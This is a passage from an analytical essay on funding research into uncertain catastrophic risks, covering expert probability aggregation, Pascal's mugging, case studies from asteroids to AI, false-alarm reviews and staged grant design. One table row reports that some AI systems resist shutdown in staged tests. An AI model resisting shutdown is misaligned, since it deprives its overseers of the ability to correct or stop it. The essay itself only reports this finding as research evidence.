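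The method of combining experts' probabilities can matter more than the probabilities themselves. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent belief that catastrophe won't happen, one common method gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Experts who have read the same articles are not independent, so an analyst should look for their common ground instead of adding their evidence together. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method is a serious weakness. His practical advice, which avoids that choice, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the danger.

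### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert's evidence may also be weaker than the expert realises. The formula from Ord and colleagues in the first section corrects for this by averaging two probabilities of the event, one if the argument behind the estimate is sound and one if it isn't. They break P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, into three parts, because an argument can fail through its general theory T, its model M of the particular case, or its calculations C:

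P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Errors in calculation alone are common. Ord and colleagues estimate that hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the answer. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

Applying the formula to both sides narrows the disagreement about AI. If each side's theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, its model 90% and its calculations 98%, each argument has an 87% chance of being sound. If the probability of catastrophe is 2% when an argument is unsound, the sceptics' estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.34%, and the concerned group's falls from 25% to 22%. The gap shrinks from 250-fold to about 65-fold.

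The change matters most for the sceptics. It raises their probability from 0.1% to 0.34%, and the value of the weak study from nothing to about $1bn. Even a 4% chance that their argument is wrong would give the study some value. So a sceptic can be fairly sure the danger is remote and still have good reason to pay for research.

The 2% is a guess, however, and the sceptics may already have allowed for their own mistakes. If so, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. The formula is safest for risks that have been calculated, such as an asteroid impact or a collider accident, because the analyst can see what the calculation left out.

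Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent argument reduces doubt. They are replying to the objection that the formula can never eliminate doubt, because every argument might be wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 13% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is under 2%. This is a good reason to fund a separate approach to a problem before refining the existing one.

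### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

If nobody can reduce the probability of a danger to zero, a large enough loss can outweigh any amount of doubt. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning about God. He argued that belief is the better bet, however small the chance that God exists, because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in a 2009 dialogue that the reward need not be infinite. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet. Someone who always maximises expected value would then have to hand the wallet over.

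Arguments about human extinction can come close to this. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people might live in the future. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, or be confident that a project would reduce the risk rather than increase it.

In the $10bn example, suppose the danger has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real but would cause a practically unlimited loss. The government should then buy protection, and a conclusive study is worth almost $10bn because it would very probably show that the protection was unnecessary. The weak study is worth nothing because the government should still buy protection after an imperfect all-clear. Huge stakes can therefore justify spending on protection, but they make most real research useless.

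Philosophers and economists have suggested several ways to block the mugging:

- **Limit how much any outcome can matter.** The mugger then can't keep raising the offer. But near the limit, saving ten billion lives counts for hardly more than saving one billion, which many people find unacceptable.
- **Lower the probability as the promise grows.** Robin Hanson has suggested that few people can be in a position to decide the fate of enormous numbers of others, so a claim to be one of them deserves suspicion in proportion. This works if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises.
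- **Ignore very small probabilities.** The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. But a danger with a one-in-100,000 chance each year is below it in any single year and well above it over a century.
- **Discount extravagant estimates.** In the first section's example of GiveWell's argument, an estimated return of 100 times a project's cost shrank to about 2.2. If the margin of error grows with the claim, an estimate of 10,000 shrinks to only 2.002. As before, this depends on returns following a bell curve.
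- **Consider the opposite possibility.** Another god might punish Pascal's belief, and the mugger might use the money to do harm. This helps only if the opposite outcome is about as likely and as important.

Under the maximality rule, nobody is obliged to pay the mugger if at least one reasonable probability makes refusing the better choice, though the rule may still allow paying.

Critics who describe all research on AI catastrophe as a response to Pascal's mugging are mistaken at the probabilities in Lohn's example. Even the sceptics' 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold. With a large but finite loss of $1,000bn, the conclusive study was worth its $100m cost down to a probability of about one in 10,000. The criticism is fair when supporters can't defend any such probability and rely instead on the number of people who might live in the future.

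## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the seven cases on the points that matter most to a research funder.

| Case | What the forecast left open | What people could test | Decision the findings could change | Research cost and stakes | Stopping rule | What researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | Date and place | Number and orbits of asteroids near the Earth | Whether to deflect an asteroid or evacuate an area | About $600m by 2021; a large impact could kill 1.9 billion people | Yes, a target share of objects above a set size | Nearly all the large ones will miss the Earth this century |
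| Ozone loss | Size of the loss | Reaction rates and the ozone overhead | Whether to restrict CFCs beyond spray cans | Very little in 1974, then a decade of national programmes; more ultraviolet light worldwide | No | The models had left out reactions on cloud particles |
| Nuclear winter | Chance and size of a war, and the cooling | Fuel in cities, soot, and how high smoke rises | Targeting and food reserves | $5.5m in fiscal 1986; famine in many countries | No | The cooling depends heavily on what burns and how |
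| Earthquakes | Date (Tokai); very little (Parkfield) | Whether faults give a recognisable sign beforehand | Whether to issue warnings or strengthen buildings | About $1.8m a year at Parkfield and more in Japan; thousands of deaths | A deadline that prompted a review at Parkfield; none for Tokai | No detectable sign came before the 2004 Parkfield earthquake |
| Pandemics | Virus, date and death toll | Which viruses already infect people, and which vaccine designs work | Whether to search animals, monitor people or develop vaccines | $1.2bn proposed for one virus catalogue; 5–150 million deaths from pandemic influenza | No | Work on known coronaviruses sped up the COVID-19 vaccines |
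| AI safety research | Date, probability and extent of harm | Behaviour of existing systems and the pace of AI research | Whether to fund research now or later, and what to regulate | About $40m in one 2025 call for proposals; losses up to extinction | No | Some systems resist shutdown in staged tests |
| AI extinction estimates | Probability, from near zero to above 10% | Short-range forecasts of AI progress | Public spending and limits on AI development | $2,000–$10,000 per forecaster; extinction | No | Months of debate changed few minds |

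In all seven cases the research cost little compared with the possible loss, so that comparison, which supporters of research often begin with, can't explain why some programmes did much better than others. Uncertainty about timing can't explain it either. Nobody could say when the next large asteroid impact or the Tokai earthquake would happen, yet NASA nearly finished its first asteroid catalogue while Japan waited four decades for a warning sign. Astronomers can calculate years ahead whether a particular asteroid will hit, whereas nobody had shown that the sign the Japanese committee depended on existed.

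Good findings also had little effect unless someone was ready to act on them. Governments were already arguing about CFCs when the British team measured the ozone loss. Nuclear winter researchers could test many parts of their forecast too, but both superpowers used the results to support policies they already favoured.

Several of the most useful results, such as the Halley ozone record and the Parkfield recordings, didn't depend on the forecast being right. A funder who can't judge a forecast can therefore ask what a project would be worth if the forecast were false.

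Research could also cause harm. Falling estimates of ozone loss gave governments a reason to delay action, and a search for dangerous viruses could start an outbreak.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

These seven cases are not a fair sample of warnings. People remember the ozone hole because the warning was right and Tokai because the prediction system failed, but they forget most warnings about things that never happened. A fairer test would take a long list of warnings and check how each one turned out.

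In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 warnings about health and the environment that critics had called false alarms, and accepted that only four were. The review built on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which had reached the same count.

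A case had to meet two criteria. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence meant 67% or more on a scale borrowed from climate science. The full list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
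| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The list also includes ozone depletion, as a real risk.

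Four false alarms is strikingly few for a list that critics of regulation had largely supplied. But another 32 cases are uncertain. If they all proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false alarms, more than the 28 real risks.

The main criticism concerns those 28. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the earlier paper used questionable criteria to call highly uncertain risks real, such as treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and reported associations between exposure and disease as proven causes. Cox thinks these criteria may explain why the researchers found so few false alarms, since they could classify a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other analysts might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

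The review's definition also makes it a poor guide to research funding, because it excludes decisions that only led to further study. In 1998 a paper about 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but large studies found none. Health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine, so the case counts as an unregulated alarm under that definition, though a research funder would count it as a false alarm.

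Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reports a much higher rate of false alarms. Mazur examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. His rate of 42% is probably a better guide than four in 88, because an earlier researcher had picked the cases for being controversial rather than for being alleged mistakes. A funder could accept that rate, since research on a warning with a 58% chance of being right is often worthwhile. But a record of warnings about food additives and pesticides is little evidence of how often warnings of global catastrophe are right.

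### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Of the four false alarms, swine flu is the closest to the cases in the first table. In January 1976 a new influenza strain made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, and three popular theories about influenza cycles suggested that an epidemic would follow. President Ford asked Congress for $135m to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among the roughly 40 million people who had received the vaccine.

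The decision to spend $135m on vaccination was easier to defend than its reputation suggests. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7bn and $3.9bn. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size and done no harm, the spending was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 2% for a loss like that of 1957, or 3.5% for one like that of 1968. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, even in hindsight.

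However, officials gave little attention to one adviser's cheaper proposal to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. His committee never properly discussed it, although its chairman and a few members reportedly rejected it during a break because they thought distribution would take too long. There was also evidence that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms.

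Hansen and Tickner conclude that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms. In this case, officials already had a reassuring study and did not change the plan in response, so another study might not have changed it either.

### Believing a warning and investigating it

A warning can deserve research even if it is probably false. Philosophers explain this by separating reasons to believe a hypothesis from reasons to pursue it, that is, to spend time and money working on it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) traces the modern form of the distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who introduced it in 1977 to solve a puzzle about scientific progress. A new theory usually has less evidence behind it than its established rival, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new one could catch up.

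When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most research still favoured excess acid as the cause. Other scientists had good reason both to doubt the idea and to test it. Researchers can also have good reason to accept a result but little reason to pursue it further. The mathematician David Hilbert, for example, solved a long-standing problem in the theory of invariants so thoroughly that he left little more to work on.

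Some reasons to pursue a hypothesis are not evidence for it. Testability, for example, helps researchers find out whether a hypothesis is true but doesn't make it more likely to be true. Likewise, the size of a possible catastrophe can justify studying the danger but is no reason to think the danger is real. A funder can therefore pay for research on AI catastrophe without believing the forecast, and the forecasters shouldn't cite the grant as support for their probabilities.

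Fischer describes an economic version of the idea, in which the value of pursuing a project is

expected gain in knowledge − cost.

The expected gain is the sum of what scientists would learn from each possible result, weighted by that result's probability. Fischer doubts that anyone can calculate this precisely. Knowledge and money have no common unit, and researchers may not foresee every possible result, as the ozone modellers found.

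The value-of-information calculation avoids the problem of units by counting only how much a finding would improve a decision, so it can give a different answer from Fischer's formula. A study of burning cities might teach scientists a lot about smoke but be worth nothing to a defence ministry that will keep its policy whatever the study finds. A science agency could reasonably fund the study even if the ministry refuses.

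### Why Popper's criterion doesn't settle the matter

People who object to vague warnings can appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. "A catastrophe will come some day" fails this test, but "no catastrophe will ever come" passes, since a single catastrophe would refute it. This logical difference doesn't show which claim is more likely, so a funder who trusted only falsifiable claims would favour the reassuring one for no good reason.

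Popper's criterion applies to claims, but funders choose projects. A project can test the measurable parts of a warning even when nobody can test the whole warning. For example, studies of the burnable material in cities test part of the nuclear winter warning. Other projects test no hypothesis. In 1820 the physicist André-Marie Ampère moved a magnetic needle around a wire to find out how the two were related, before he had a theory to check. Astronomers discovered pulsars by accident in 1967 with a radio telescope that could record unusually rapid changes in radio signals.

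Falsifiable claims also aren't always worth testing. Fischer cites an argument that the demand for testable models in particle physics has moved the field away from simple, general theories and towards narrow, complicated ones. A test may also be possible in principle but not in practice. With current technology, physicists would need a collider about 10 million km across to study the energies at which gravity affects particle collisions.

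Falsifiability is still useful to a funder, because if researchers can say which result would prove them wrong, the funder can write a stopping rule. A funder can reasonably prefer falsifiable projects for that reason, but should not refuse all others on that basis.

### Many warnings and one budget

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while each one takes a lot of resources to check. Grave warnings cause the same difficulty, because a study that looks worthwhile by itself may have to compete with hundreds of others that look just as good.

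Suppose a funder has $1bn and receives 200 warnings, each about a possible loss of $1,000bn that $10bn of protection would prevent. A conclusive study of any one danger costs $100m. As the first section showed, such a study is worth its price if the chance that the danger is real is more than about one in 10,000, and nobody can show that the chance is lower than that for a vague warning. If the funder's rule is to study every grave warning, it must therefore fund all 200 studies, at a cost of $20bn. It can afford only ten, and the rule gives no way to choose them. Ranking the warnings by the size of the loss would only encourage people to claim larger losses, as in Pascal's mugging.

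If four of the 200 dangers are real, ten studies chosen at random will cover 0.2 of them on average. The funder could instead start with a grant of $1m for each warning, at a total cost of $200m. Suppose these small studies flag 60% of the real dangers and 10% of the others, the same rates as the weak study in the first section. They will flag about 22 warnings, of which 2.4 are real. The remaining $800m pays for full studies of eight of the 22, and these cover

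8 × 2.4/22 ≈ 0.87

real dangers on average. That is over four times as many for the same money.

The rates are invented, but the funder still gains if the first grants are much less accurate, as long as they flag real dangers about 1.3 times as often as unreal ones. If they are no better than chance, the full studies will cover 0.16 real dangers instead of 0.2, a small loss. With 1,000 warnings, the first round would use up the whole budget, so the funder must also limit the number of first grants.

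Some evidence suggests that first grants should be short. Fischer reports the philosopher Jamie Shaw's reading of studies that compared reviewers' scores with the later success of the research. The scores had some predictive value for periods of less than five years, but not for longer ones. A funder who reviews projects every two or three years therefore asks reviewers for predictions they can sometimes make.

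At each review, the funder could use Laudan's proposal to favour research that is solving problems fastest. One objection is that a new field has no record to judge, though the first grants would produce some evidence. Another is that a slow field may speed up. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, but a more powerful collider might reveal one. A field can also be slow because few people work in it, so a funder should find out why progress was slow before cutting its funding.

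Small grants suit some risks better than others. A grant of $1m could pay for a workshop to plan an asteroid search, but not for the search itself. Small grants would also suit long-term monitoring badly. It needs a separate budget, because otherwise the first strict review will probably close it.

### What experts gain from warning

A researcher who warns of a danger may also receive the grant to study it, which gives them a motive to exaggerate. Exaggeration does the most harm when the true probability is very low. In the $10bn example, a conclusive study of a danger with a one-in-50,000 chance of being real is worth about $20m. If an expert overstates that chance as one in 5,000, the study appears to be worth $198m, and the funder wrongly pays $100m for it. If the true probability were 1%, a tenfold exaggeration would not change the decision to buy the study, but it could lead the government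 to buy the protection without waiting for the result.

The evidence that experts exaggerate for money is indirect. Fischer cites Heesen, who argues that scientists have an incentive to publish more results and do less to make sure that others can reproduce them. This suggests that career interests can conflict with accuracy, but his argument isn't about warnings.

Mazur's findings give little support to the suspicion that scientists invent dangers to win grants. He found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups. Scientists depend on research grants at least as much as those groups do, so a strong tendency to invent dangers should have made their warnings valid less often. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was an exception, since she had some scientific training but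 wrote as a journalist. Mazur also found that warnings promoted with unusual effort were as likely to be valid as the rest, so a funder shouldn't dismiss a warning because its author seeks attention.

Other people gain from denying a danger. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents and other sources showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on risks from their products, whether or not the risks were real. They also cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that assessors with an interest in a technology typically underestimate its risks, partly because they assume that hazards they haven't identified pose no risk. Government agencies can also be reluctant to acknowledge a problem, since the public will then expect them to act. A funder who discounts warnings from people with something to gain should also discount reassurances from such people.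 In AI, safety researchers may gain from high estimates of the risk and companies from low ones.

Funders can reduce the problem without knowing anyone's motives. They can favor studies that are worth their cost over a wide range of probabilities, so that an inflated estimate has little effect on the decision. They can also give the first study to someone other than the person who gave the warning. Excluding everyone with a stake would go too far, because in a small field it might rule out most of the people who understand the subject.

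Another safeguard is to design research that succeeds whatever it finds. Fischer calls this a "no-lose situation" and gives the search for the Higgs boson as an example. Theory required either the particle or some other new phenomenon, which would have been just as interesting, to appear at energies the Large Hadron Collider could reach. A study of a possible catastrophe could come close to this if the funder promised in advance to publish a reassuring result and to support the team's next project on the same terms whatever the study found. The researchers would then have less to lose by finding that the danger was small.

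Hansen and Tickner recommend being open about disagreement. Ford's experts voted unanimously for the vaccination programme in 1976, but many of those he consulted felt he had already made up his mind. A funder could ask one member of each panel to write the case against the majority's recommendation, and publish it with the decision so that later reviewers can see which objections proved right.
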